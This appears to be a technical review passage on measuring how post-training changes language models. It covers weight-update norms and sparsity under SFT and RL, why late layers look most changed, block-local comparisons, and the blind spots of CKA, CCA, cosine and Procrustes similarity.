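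Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two models addresses both problems. If all the weights move together along this line, each matrix's contributions add up exactly to the difference in score. However, the result also depends on models between the two checkpoints, which may behave unlike either.

### Rescaling that changes the weights but not the model

Before each attention block and each MLP, a typical language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called the gain. Multiplying the gain by 4 and dividing the matrices that read the result by 4 doesn't change the function the model computes. If we do this to both the base and the tuned model, the raw norms of the changes to those matrices fall to a quarter, but their relative norms stay the same because ΔW and W shrink by the same factor.

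The MLPs of most current models allow a similar exchange. An up-projection expands the input to more coordinates, a gate multiplies each coordinate by a separately computed factor, and a down-projection returns the result to the width of the residual stream. Multiplying the up-projection by a number and dividing the down-projection by the same number does not change the output.

Suppose an MLP's up-projection and down-projection each have a norm of 100, and post-training changes the first by 1 and the second by 5. A researcher might summarise the change to the MLP with a pooled relative norm, which divides the root of the summed squared changes by the root of the summed squared weights. The table shows three versions of the same pair of models.

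| Version | Up-projection: norm, change | Down-projection: norm, change | Relative change of each | Pooled relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 100, 1 | 100, 5 | 1%, 5% | 3.6% |
| Up × 4, down ÷ 4 | 400, 4 | 25, 1.25 | 1%, 5% | 1.0% |
| Up ÷ 4, down × 4 | 25, 0.25 | 400, 20 | 1%, 5% | 5.0% |

The pooled figure can fall anywhere between 1 and 5 percent, depending on a choice of scale that does not affect behaviour, because it gives most weight to the matrix with the larger norm. Reporting the relative norm of each matrix separately avoids this problem, provided that the whole matrix is scaled by the same factor. Rescaling each intermediate coordinate by a different number would change even the separate relative norms.

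Training could in principle rescale weights in the tuned model alone. If the up-projection grew by 10 percent and the down-projection shrank to match, their relative changes would be 10 and 9 percent, and the model would behave exactly as before. A small change of this kind has no first-order effect on any score. For the same reason, the gradient has no component in this direction, so plain gradient descent hardly moves along it. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, adjusts the step for each weight separately and can drift further. Still, most of a large update is probably not rescaling.

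### How SFT and reinforcement learning differ

Qi and colleagues measured weight changes in 12 series of published checkpoints, using a relative norm pooled over all of a model's attention and MLP matrices. SFT changed the weights by between 0.6 and 29 percent, while DPO or RL after SFT changed them by 0.03 to 0.7 percent. When RL started directly from the base model, the change was 0.1 to 0.5 percent in four cases and about 8 percent in two others.

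The two exceptions probably come from subtracting the wrong checkpoint. For UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B as the starting point, which its developers had already post-trained. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead list Qwen3-14B-Base, and they found that 68.3 percent of the tuned model's weights were identical to that checkpoint's. So many exact matches would be very unlikely if training had started elsewhere. For the other exception, a web-research agent, Qi and colleagues subtract the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, while Zhu and colleagues list the post-trained Qwen3-8B as the starting point.

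The wrong reference would also explain a surprising result about UniReason. Qi and colleagues found that the weights of its SFT and RL versions had moved almost equally far, by 8.4 and 8.25 percent, and in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. They conclude that the training algorithm hardly affects the update when the data and computing budget match. But if both measured changes include the same large gap between two Qwen3 checkpoints, they will look alike regardless of the algorithm. The published figures imply that the SFT and RL versions differ from each other by about 1.6 percent, which would be an ordinary change for SFT if RL had barely moved the weights.

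*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the same UniReason models and reported that SFT and RL each changed about 98 percent of the parameters, with total changes of nearly equal size. (The paper gives the number of changed parameters as 1.44 billion, about a tenth of a 14-billion-parameter model, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) A different threshold for counting a weight as changed could explain the high percentages but not the nearly equal totals, especially since the SFT run used a learning rate 50 times higher. Here too, the most likely explanation is that the changes were measured against the wrong reference checkpoint. The result is therefore poor evidence for the paper's claim that SFT and RL modify a comparable share of the weights.

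Zhu and colleagues argue that RL also differs from SFT in the kind of change it makes. They studied RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, and found that it barely changed the singular values of the weight matrices and only slightly rotated their leading directions. SFT changed both much more. Qi and colleagues instead report that singular values hardly changed under either method. The cosine between the ordered lists of singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case, even where the weights had moved by 29 percent.

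This cosine is a weak test because two unrelated random matrices of the same shape also have almost identical singular values. A stricter measure is the largest change in any singular value, as a share of the matrix's largest one. This averaged 8.6 percent after the SFT run with the biggest update, but at most 0.03 percent when DPO or RL followed SFT. So the two studies are compatible, and SFT changes the singular values more than DPO or RL.

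But this may be true simply because SFT makes bigger updates. Zhu and colleagues show that the singular values cannot move further in total than the norm of the update. Dividing the largest shift by the relative norm gives 0.04 to 0.41 for the SFT runs that Qi and colleagues studied, and 0.04 to 0.33 for the DPO and RL runs that followed. These ratios are rough because the published figures for the later runs have only one significant digit, but they show no clear difference between the methods for updates of equal size. When Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RL models trained separately from the same base, they matched the models on mathematics performance, not update size. The spectral evidence therefore shows that RL changes the weights less, but it is weaker evidence that RL changes them differently.

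There is better evidence that the directions matter more than the singular values. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on a game of combining four playing cards to make 24, then tested them on a variant with changed card values. Long SFT reduced accuracy on the variant. Restoring the original directions that belonged to the largest fifth of the singular values recovered 70 to 80 percent of the model's performance on the variant, while the singular values had much less influence. All the accuracies were low, between about 9 and 20 percent, so the recovery figures rest on small differences.

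The angle by which a direction rotates can't replace a norm as a measure of how much a matrix changed, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny update can rotate their directions a long way. Jin and colleagues found angles of 25 to 30 degrees for the leading directions of one matrix, rising towards 90 degrees for the weakest. The rotation of the weakest directions may be due more to how close together their singular values are than to how much training changed them.

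### How many weights change?

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared checkpoints from seven training algorithms and found that RL changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's parameters. Nearly every matrix in the models had a similarly small share of changed weights, so the count can't be used to locate the new behaviour in particular layers.

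The updates were also nearly full-rank. This is compatible with the stable ranks of about 11 to 89 that Qi and colleagues found for DPO and RL after SFT, because rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, while stable rank depends mainly on the large ones. An update can have thousands of tiny singular values and still have most of its size in a few dozen directions.

Later counts range from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, mainly because of how computers store the weights. Most developers run their models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that a weight must move by about 1/256 of its size before its bf16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008. At a typical RL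 learning rate, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bf16 value.

In experiments with five models, about 99 percent of the parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent of the bf16 values stayed the same. Most training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates add up until the bf16 value changes. *AuroraRL* (2026) similarly reports that only 1.27 percent of the parameters whose 32-bit value changed in a step also changed in bf16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) counted the same updates in several formats. Nearly all the weights changed in 32-bit precision, compared with 2.4 percent in fp16 (a 16-bit format more precise than bf16), 0.6 percent in bf16, and 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format.

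We can infer little about a whole training run from counts for a single step. If the steps had random signs, 400 of them would move a weight by roughly 0.00006, which is close to the threshold for a weight of 0.02. We would therefore expect many weights to have changed by the end and many others to look untouched. Zhu and colleagues found roughly this when they compared the starting and final checkpoints of published RL models, where 8 to 64 percent of the weights had changed. In the three SFT models they examined, the share was 81 to over 99 percent.

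The higher figures for RL are partly due to the threshold. Zhu and colleagues counted any difference between the stored bf16 values, and they criticise the fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. But the tolerance can hide changes only in weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, because neighbouring bf16 values above that are more than 0.00001 apart. In a matrix whose weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, about 8 percent of weights are below 0.002 in magnitude.

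The length and variety of training probably matter more. In two checkpoints from an unusually long RL project covering mathematics, coding, science and logic puzzles, 62 to 64 percent of the weights had changed. In three models that other developers trained from the same starting point, on mathematics or code alone, 46 to 55 percent had changed.

Researchers disagree about why RL leaves so many weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest the main reason is that the model trains on text close to what it already produces. Miahi and Belilovsky think low precision and small learning rates are enough to explain it, and note that RL becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Zhu and colleagues agree that most of the apparent sparsity disappears at higher learning rates, but think the structure of the pretrained weights also influences which weights RL changes.

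To test this, they rotated two of the attention matrices in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base so that the rotations cancelled out and the model's function stayed the same. In layer 20 they also shuffled the attention heads. They then trained the altered and the original model with RL. In the two altered layers, the positions of the changed weights overlapped with those in the original model no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in all other layers remained high.

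Zhu and colleagues read this as proof that the structure of the weights guides training. A simpler possible explanation is that a rotation changes which entries are small, and small entries cross the bf16 threshold most easily. Either way, the list of changed entries depends on the coordinates in which the model's weights are stored. Ranking layers by the share of changed weights has a related flaw, because a layer with larger weights will show fewer changes after the same training.

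When a training program keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights, updates too small to change the stored weights are permanently lost. For this case, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives conditions under which the first-order reduction in training loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the share of weights that change. Under those conditions, the share affects how much the model learns at each step.

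Even an exact list of changed weights would not show which weights had to change. In *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov picked 1 percent of a model's parameters at random and trained only those with RL. Across three models and two kinds of task, this matched or exceeded the results of training all the parameters.

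## Why do the layers nearest the output so often look most changed?

Three things could explain the late peak in weight and hidden-state measures. Training may make larger updates to later layers. Changes made anywhere in the model may accumulate along the residual stream, so that the last hidden states contain all of them. Or the late layers may implement what the model has newly learned. All three explanations can be true at once, but only the last would justify saying that alignment sits near the output.

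### How changes pile up

Let F_k be the function that block k of the base model computes, including the addition to the residual stream, so that the hidden state after the block is h_k = F_k(h_{k−1}). A prime marks the tuned model. The difference between the two models after block k is

h′_k − h_k = [F_k(h′_{k−1}) − F_k(h_{k−1})] + [F′_k(h′_{k−1}) − F_k(h′_{k−1})].

The first bracket is inherited change: the base model's block receives two different inputs and gives two different outputs. The second is local change, the difference between the two versions of the block on the same input. Call it d_k. For small differences, the first bracket is roughly J_k(h′_{k−1} − h_{k−1}), where J_k is the matrix of derivatives of F_k. Substituting the same formula for each earlier block gives

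h′_k − h_k ≈ d_k + J_k d_{k−1} + J_k J_{k−1} d_{k−2} + … + J_k ⋯ J_2 d_1.

The difference after block k therefore contains the local change of every block up to that point, as later blocks have transformed it.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1, and each of four blocks multiplies it by 1.5. Retraining changes only block 1, which now multiplies by 1.6.

| After block | Base state | Tuned state | Raw difference | Relative difference | Local change |
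|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 6.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 0.15 | 6.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.60 | 0.23 | 6.7% | 0 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 5.40 | 0.34 | 6.7% | 0 |

The raw difference is largest after block 4, which training did not change. Dividing by the size of the base state removes the rise here only because training changed a single block. If all four blocks went from 1.5 to 1.6, the relative difference after each block would be 6.7, 13.8, 21.4 and 29.5 percent, even though every block changed equally. A curve that rises towards the output is therefore weak evidence that the late blocks changed more than the others.

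Studies of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, show how such differences travel through real models. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) quantized one layer of OPT-2.7b at a time and left the rest intact. The relative error stayed level through all the later layers, apart from small fluctuations, much as in the table. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) quantized every block of five Qwen3 models and separated inherited error from local error. Inherited error was the largest part in each third of the network. The middle blocks amplified it in the smaller models, but mostly passed it on or slightly reduced it in the larger ones.

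Blocks can also cancel part of the change they receive from earlier blocks. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, found that the error a block adds in a quantized Qwen3-32B tends to point against the error it receives. Over the first 48 of the model's 64 blocks, this cancelled about half of the growth in squared error that the added errors would otherwise have caused. When they removed the opposing part in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative error nearly tripled. A randomly initialised version of the model showed almost no cancellation, so the model seems to acquire it in pretraining.

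It is unclear how far this applies to post-training. Unlike rounding, training favours changes that reach the output, so later blocks may cancel less of them. Some cancellation probably still occurs, though. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained LoRA adapters in every layer of a model and found that the drift of its hidden states on mathematics peaked at 139 percent at layer 36, then fell to 100 percent by layer 48.

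### Growth of the residual stream

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, which inflates raw distances near the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Heimersheim and Turner with observing that this growth is exponential across the layers of several models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

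*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If L blocks each add an unrelated vector of length 1, the residual stream has a typical length of √L. The next block must add a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence, which makes the stream even longer.

Suppose the residual stream grows from length 10 to length 44, and the base and tuned states differ by 10 percent at both ends. The raw distance rises from 1 to 4.4, while the relative distance stays the same. Relative distance has the opposite bias when later blocks carry an early change forward unaltered, because it falls even though the change stays the same size. A difference of length 1 is 10 percent of the early stream but only 2.3 percent of the late one.

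Relative distance is usually the better guide to what later blocks respond to, because most models rescale the stream before it enters each block. CKA and the usual form of Procrustes distance (the distance left after the best rotation) are also unaffected by the stream's overall size, so its growth can't explain their late peaks, although change inherited from earlier layers still can.

### Comparing one block at a time

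A block-local test removes inherited change by giving both versions of a block the same input:

1. Run the tuned model on a text and record the hidden states that enter block k at every token position. The block needs all of them, because its attention part reads earlier positions.
2. Pass these states through the tuned version of block k and through the base version.
3. Subtract the second output from the first.

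The result is the local change d_k. In the numerical example, it is 0.10 for block 1 and zero for the other blocks. It also identifies only block 1 in the four-block model that learned to refuse.

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) uses this comparison to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. This takes about as much compute as running the model twice. The measure adds up the local changes across all layers at the last token, so the results don't show how local change varies with depth.

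Nuti and colleagues found that local change and hidden-state distance can move in opposite directions. For Llama 2 7B, they wrote prompts that contained several examples of refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the final hidden states of the base and tuned models at first became more alike, because the base model also began to refuse, but the summed local changes grew. Two models can thus reach similar final states through different computations, and comparing only those states would miss the difference.

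One could instead feed both versions of the block the base model's hidden states. The two tests can disagree if the tuned block has learned to respond to something that only the tuned upstream blocks produce, so both are worth running. The difference between their results is the interaction term in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition.

Late blocks tend to write larger outputs, so it would be reasonable to divide the size of each local change by the length of the residual stream before comparing layers. Even then, a large local change shows only that the block now computes something different, which may not affect the behaviour in question. When Nuti and colleagues scaled the local changes up or down by as much as 25 percent, the models' answers to questions about beliefs and personality shifted, but they scaled all layers together, so the result doesn't show which layers mattered.

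### Do later layers receive larger updates?

Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so people often argue that layers near the output get larger ones. Whether they do depends on where the model rescales its residual stream. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that gradients at the start of training grow towards the output in the original transformer design, which rescales the stream after each addition. It found roughly equal gradients across layers in the design most current models use, which rescales the input to each attention or feed-forward block. *NormFormer* (2021) found significantly larger gradients in the early layers of a model with this second design. These measurements come from the start of pretraining, so gradients in an already trained model could differ.

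Larger gradients also don't necessarily produce larger updates. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a layer whose gradients are always ten times as large as another's takes steps of about the same size. A late layer will move further if its learning rate is higher or if its gradients are more consistent from step to step.

Zhao and colleagues found that raw weight changes in OLMo2-13B roughly doubled towards the output. Part of such a rise may occur because the weights themselves are larger in later layers. The *Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that the matrices that write into the residual stream grow in norm with depth, so a larger raw change in a later layer can be the same relative change.

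### Billa's 240 fine-tuning runs

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested the update-size explanation by controlling the size of the updates. Billa did 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including text encoders such as BERT, language models such as GPT-2, and two networks that are not transformers. Each run continued training a model on Wikipedia sentences with one objective. Some objectives trained the model to predict the next token or restore masked words. Others, which Billa calls contrastive, trained it to give two versions of the same text similar hidden states.

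Billa passed 290 probe inputs, short mathematical and relational items, through each model before and after training. The comparison used hidden states averaged over tokens at seven depths, from 10 to 100 percent of the way through the network. Each depth received a CKA value and a Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 (identical up to rotation) to about 1.41. Billa summarised each run by the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances. A slope of 0.5 means the fitted distance rises by 0.5 over the full depth of the model.

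Change rose towards the output in 189 of 190 standard runs. Those runs cover 38 combinations of model and objective, each under five training setups, and two of the setups favour late layers by design. One lowers the learning rate by 5 percent per layer from top to bottom, so the first of 12 layers trains at about 57 percent of the top rate. The other freezes the lower half of the model. However, change also rose towards the output in all 38 runs with the same learning rate in every layer, and in 12 runs on larger models, so the pattern doesn't depend on those two setups.

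For the control, Billa rescaled the update of every layer after each optimiser step:

ΔW ← 0.001 × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW.

Each layer then moves by exactly 0.1 percent of its own norm per step, in the direction the optimiser computed. If late layers changed most only because they took larger steps, the slope should disappear. Billa applied the control to five small models with four objectives each, and later to two larger models. The table gives some of the contrasts.

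| Model | Block type | Objective | Slope, standard | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | contrastive (SimCSE) | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | next token | 0.131 | about 0 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
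| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In a sequential block, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output. In a parallel block, both parts read the same state. Among the five small models, those with sequential blocks kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. By Billa's count, the two with parallel blocks kept it in 2 of 8, both times in CodeGen. The objective also mattered. In the four small models that predict text from left to right, the slope survived in 7 of 8 cases with next-token or span-filling objectives but in only 2 of 8 with contrastive ones. (Pythia's slope of 0.018 for span filling counts as surviving in the second tally but not in the first.)

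The difference between block types did not persist at larger scale. With next-token training, the slope was positive for both types at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters. OPT's slope had exceeded Pythia's by 0.296 at the small size but was 0.166 below it at the larger one. Billa describes this as a narrowing and concludes that the late peak has several parts, which depend on architecture, objective and scale. Each comparison uses only one run per cell, and the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, so block type may not be the cause at either size.

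### What equal steps leave unexplained

The slope that remained in GPT-2 after the control came mostly from one jump at the end. In the standard next-token run, GPT-2's distance was 0.147 at 90 percent depth and 0.795 at the end. Without the last point, the slope drops from 0.513 to 0.09, or from 0.605 to 0.11 with equal steps. The measurement may have contributed to the jump. GPT-2 rescales the stream once more after its last block, and standard software returns the last hidden state after this step, so the final point may not be comparable with the other six.

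Pythia-160m's slope of about zero is misleading in a different way, because the change was far from even across depth. With equal steps, its distance rose from 0.37 at 10 percent depth to 0.96 at 40 percent and then fell to 0.48, a pattern that a straight line cannot describe.

The control also altered how much the models changed overall. Billa chose the step size to produce about as much change as standard training, but in the Pythia run the distances were on average five times as large. With the contrastive objective SimCSE, the distance at 10 percent depth in OPT-125m rose from 0.009 to 1.19, close to the maximum. When the hidden states at almost every depth barely resemble the originals, the slope is weak evidence of where the model learned the objective. Billa suggests that contrastive objectives give the early layers of these models almost no gradient, so the rescaling turns noise into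 full-sized steps.

Even with equal step sizes, layers can change by different total amounts, because the control preserves the direction of each update. If each step is 0.1 percent of a layer's norm and the steps point in unrelated directions, the layer would move by about 12.5 percent of its norm over 15,625 steps (0.001 × √15,625). A layer whose steps mostly point the same way would move much further. Late layers could therefore still change the most if their gradients are more consistent.

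Even with equal totals, a positive slope would not show that late layers play a special role. Billa treats a slope that remains as a sign of depth structure in the model itself, but change inherited from earlier layers can also produce one, as in the example with four equally altered blocks. A block-local test on the same checkpoints would help separate the two explanations.

Billa notes that the study includes no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It also has no preference tuning. The models are small and mostly older, and the control stops at 1.4 billion parameters. The weights also moved much further than in most RL. Even the estimate of 12.5 percent for unrelated steps is many times the 0.03 to 0.7 percent that Qi and colleagues reported for DPO or RL after SFT.

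Other studies do find late peaks after RL. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a model before and after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other. The cosine similarity between the two versions' hidden states fell from 0.987 at layer 1 to 0.489 at layer 28. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features, patterns that a separate network had extracted from the hidden states, over 13 GRPO checkpoints. The largest shift in any feature's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, which the paper describes as a focused edit near the output. But this is a 4.6-fold rise, about as much as the residual stream grows in Qwen3-8B-Base, so the stream's growth could explain much of the rise if the activations scale with it. That growth could not explain the fall in cosine similarity,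 which ignores vector length.

Larger gradients in late layers are probably not the reason for these peaks. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) found that the 30 percent of layers with the strongest gradient signal under GRPO carried only 35.7 percent of the total, so the signal was spread almost evenly across layers. For supervised fine-tuning, the paper cites a share above 80 percent. The comparison between gradients and hidden states is indirect because the measurements come from different studies.

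### Does the new objective act in the late layers?

If training changes a model's answers but not its scoring step, the last hidden state must change, while earlier ones need not. The last state would differ even if training had altered only the first block, so attributing the difference to the late layers is informative only if it means that the late blocks themselves learned something.

Billa offers some evidence that the objective matters. Before any fine-tuning, Billa compared each objective's gradient at the last hidden state with that of the pretraining objective. In eight of nine models, objectives whose gradients differed more tended to produce steeper slopes, although each correlation rests on only four or five objectives. The contrastive objectives, which had some of the steepest slopes, are defined directly on the last hidden state, so we should expect a large change there no matter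 which layers' weights moved.

Gemma-2-9B is more informative because its late layers had changed on instructions but not on web text. If the late peak came only from larger updates, or from changes that accumulate whatever the input, it should appear on both. Nuti and colleagues also found that the input matters. After they removed inherited change, their measure separated chats from web text well in eight of nine models. Still, an early block that responds only to instructions would produce the same late difference. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* also raises the possibility that Gemma's developers trained only the later layers.

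The best evidence that the late layers themselves contribute to a learned behavior comes from giving them the base model's hidden state. When Zhou did this with OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, its late layers still raised the preference for the learned answer by more than three logits. In most of Zhou's other comparisons, the effect of the later blocks depended on changes in earlier layers. Zhou therefore recommends that any study which places an effect of post-training in the late layers report the result of replacing them under both the base model's and the post-trained model's hidden states.

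## What do CKA and other similarity indices see, and what do they miss?

Most reports of late change in hidden states rely on a similarity index, which reduces two large tables of numbers to one score. Every index ignores some differences between the tables and gives extra weight to others. CKA ignores any vector that training adds to every state, and depends mainly on the few directions in which the states vary most. So it can stay near 1 when a model's behaviour has changed completely, and can fall sharply when little important has changed.

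### How to compute CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare networks trained separately, whose coordinates do not correspond. Instead of matching coordinates, CKA compares how each network arranges the same inputs relative to one another. The usual version, linear CKA, takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the hidden state after the chosen block. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate.
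2. Subtract each column's mean, so that the states in each table average to zero. This is called centering.
3. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the states for inputs i and j, which is large and positive if the two states point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions.
4. Multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of both matrices:

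CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out that CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector.

CKA can stay close to 1 even when tuning swaps the states of half the prompts. Suppose a base model represents four prompts, A to D, by the states (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and tuning swaps the states of C and D. The inner products of A with A, B, C and D are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in the base model and 5, 3, −5 and −3 in the tuned one. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results gives 25 + 9 + 15 + 15 = 64, while the squares of either list add up to 68. The other three prompts give the same sums, so CKA is 64/68, or 0.94.

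### Changes that leave CKA at 1

Rotating all states together does not change any inner product, so CKA between the original and rotated states is 1. Multiplying all states by the same positive number only rescales the Gram matrix, and CKA divides out the scale. Adding the same vector to every state has no effect either, because centering subtracts it.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe such invariances as decisions about which representations count as equivalent. Ignoring rotation makes sense for networks trained separately, but it discards useful information when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because later blocks read particular directions of the residual stream. If training rotated the states after block 10 by a large angle and left later blocks unchanged, the output would probably be nonsense, but CKA between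 the original and rotated states would still be 1. Zhou's test suggests that post-training doesn't rotate the states much, so one can compare the two models' coordinates directly.

The invariance to shifts is the more serious problem for studies of alignment. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states, which is called steering, and a model could learn to do something similar in post-training. Suppose post-training adds a vector c to the last hidden state of every prompt. Let w be the scoring vector for "Sorry" minus the one for "Sure". Ignoring the final rescaling, the shift raises the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by w·c on every prompt. If w·c is 5 logits and "Sure" used to lead by 3 on every prompt, "Sorry" now leads by 2. The model would refuse everything, but CKA between its last hidden states and the base model's would be exactly 1.

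Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference comes from the final output layer. But a similarity index can't detect differences it is invariant to. CKA misses a constant shift, for example, but also reporting the distance between the two models' average states would reveal it.

### Cosine, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

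Three other measures are common in this literature.

Cosine similarity compares the two models' states for one input at a time, and researchers average the results over inputs. The comparison is valid only if the two models' coordinates correspond, so it suits a base model and its tuned version but not two unrelated networks.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in each table, with weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

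*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) computes Procrustes distance after centering each table and scaling it to a total size of 1. The squared distance between tables X and Y after the best rotation is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values.

The table applies all four measures to the four prompts, under five possible changes.

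| Change from base to tuned states | CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes distance | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All states double in length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All states shift by (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| The second coordinate becomes four times as large | 0.47 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| C and D swap places | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

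CKA and CCA rank the last two changes in opposite orders. Stretching a coordinate neither adds nor removes information, and it leaves CCA unchanged but reduces CKA by more than half. Swapping C and D destroys the pattern in the second coordinate. The mean canonical correlation drops to 0.5 because one of the two patterns is gone, but CKA barely changes because the lost pattern accounted for little of the variance. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about which change is larger without either making a mistake.

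Cosine is the only one of the four that detects the constant shift. But if all states in both models share a large common component, cosine is high whatever else they contain. Suppose each state consists of the same vector of length 10 plus an individual part of length 1. Even if the individual parts in the two models are unrelated, the cosine is typically about 100/101, or 0.99. Centering the states first removes the common component, but then cosine, like the other three, can't detect constant shifts.

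CCA is also unreliable when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, as is normal with language models. Kornblith and colleagues prove that, in this case, any index that, like CCA, is unchanged by all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every full-rank representation. With 290 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, for example, CCA can find perfectly correlated combinations of coordinates in two models that have nothing in common. To try to avoid this, SVCCA keeps only the leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

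### One large direction can decide the score

Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of the base model's states along their i-th component and uᵢ the pattern of values that the inputs take along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and wⱼ be the same quantities for the tuned model. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / (√(Σ λᵢ²) √(Σ μⱼ²)).

CKA weights a shared component by the product of its variances in the two models, so a component with the same variance in both counts in proportion to its variance squared. Suppose both models have one component with variance 100, which they share, and one with variance 1, in which they differ completely. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. Procrustes distance weights components by variance rather than squared variance, and is 0.14 out of a maximum of 1.41.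 If later blocks use the small component to determine whether the model refuses, a CKA of 0.9999 doesn't show whether the two models refuse the same requests.

CKA can also understate how similar two models are. If they share 99 components with variance 1 and differ only in one with variance 100, their CKA is about 0.01.

Such lopsided variances are common in language models, which often have a few coordinates with values many times larger than the rest. Centering removes a large coordinate if its value is nearly the same for every input. If its value varies, with a typical deviation 10 times that of another coordinate, the large one has 100 times the variance and 10,000 times the weight in the CKA formula.

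Averaging hidden states over tokens can make a coordinate vary between prompts even if its value at each token position is the same in every prompt. Very large values often occur at the first token of a text. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of every prompt and close to zero elsewhere. Its average is 20 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 10 for a prompt of 100. If the other coordinates have averages around 1, the averaged state varies mostly with prompt length. Base and tuned models receive prompts of the same length, so CKA will be close to 1 even if everything else in their states differs. Zhao and colleagues and Billa both averaged hidden states over tokens, so their curves are worth recomputing without the first token.

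Another remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing CKA, so that all have variance 1. But noise in coordinates that hardly vary then counts as much as meaningful variation in others. CKA also loses its invariance to rotation, because the rescaling depends on the choice of coordinates.

A few unusual inputs can dominate CKA, just as a few coordinates can. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) report in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that earlier work found surprisingly high CKA between the later layers of very large networks. Another study then traced the effect to a small number of dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

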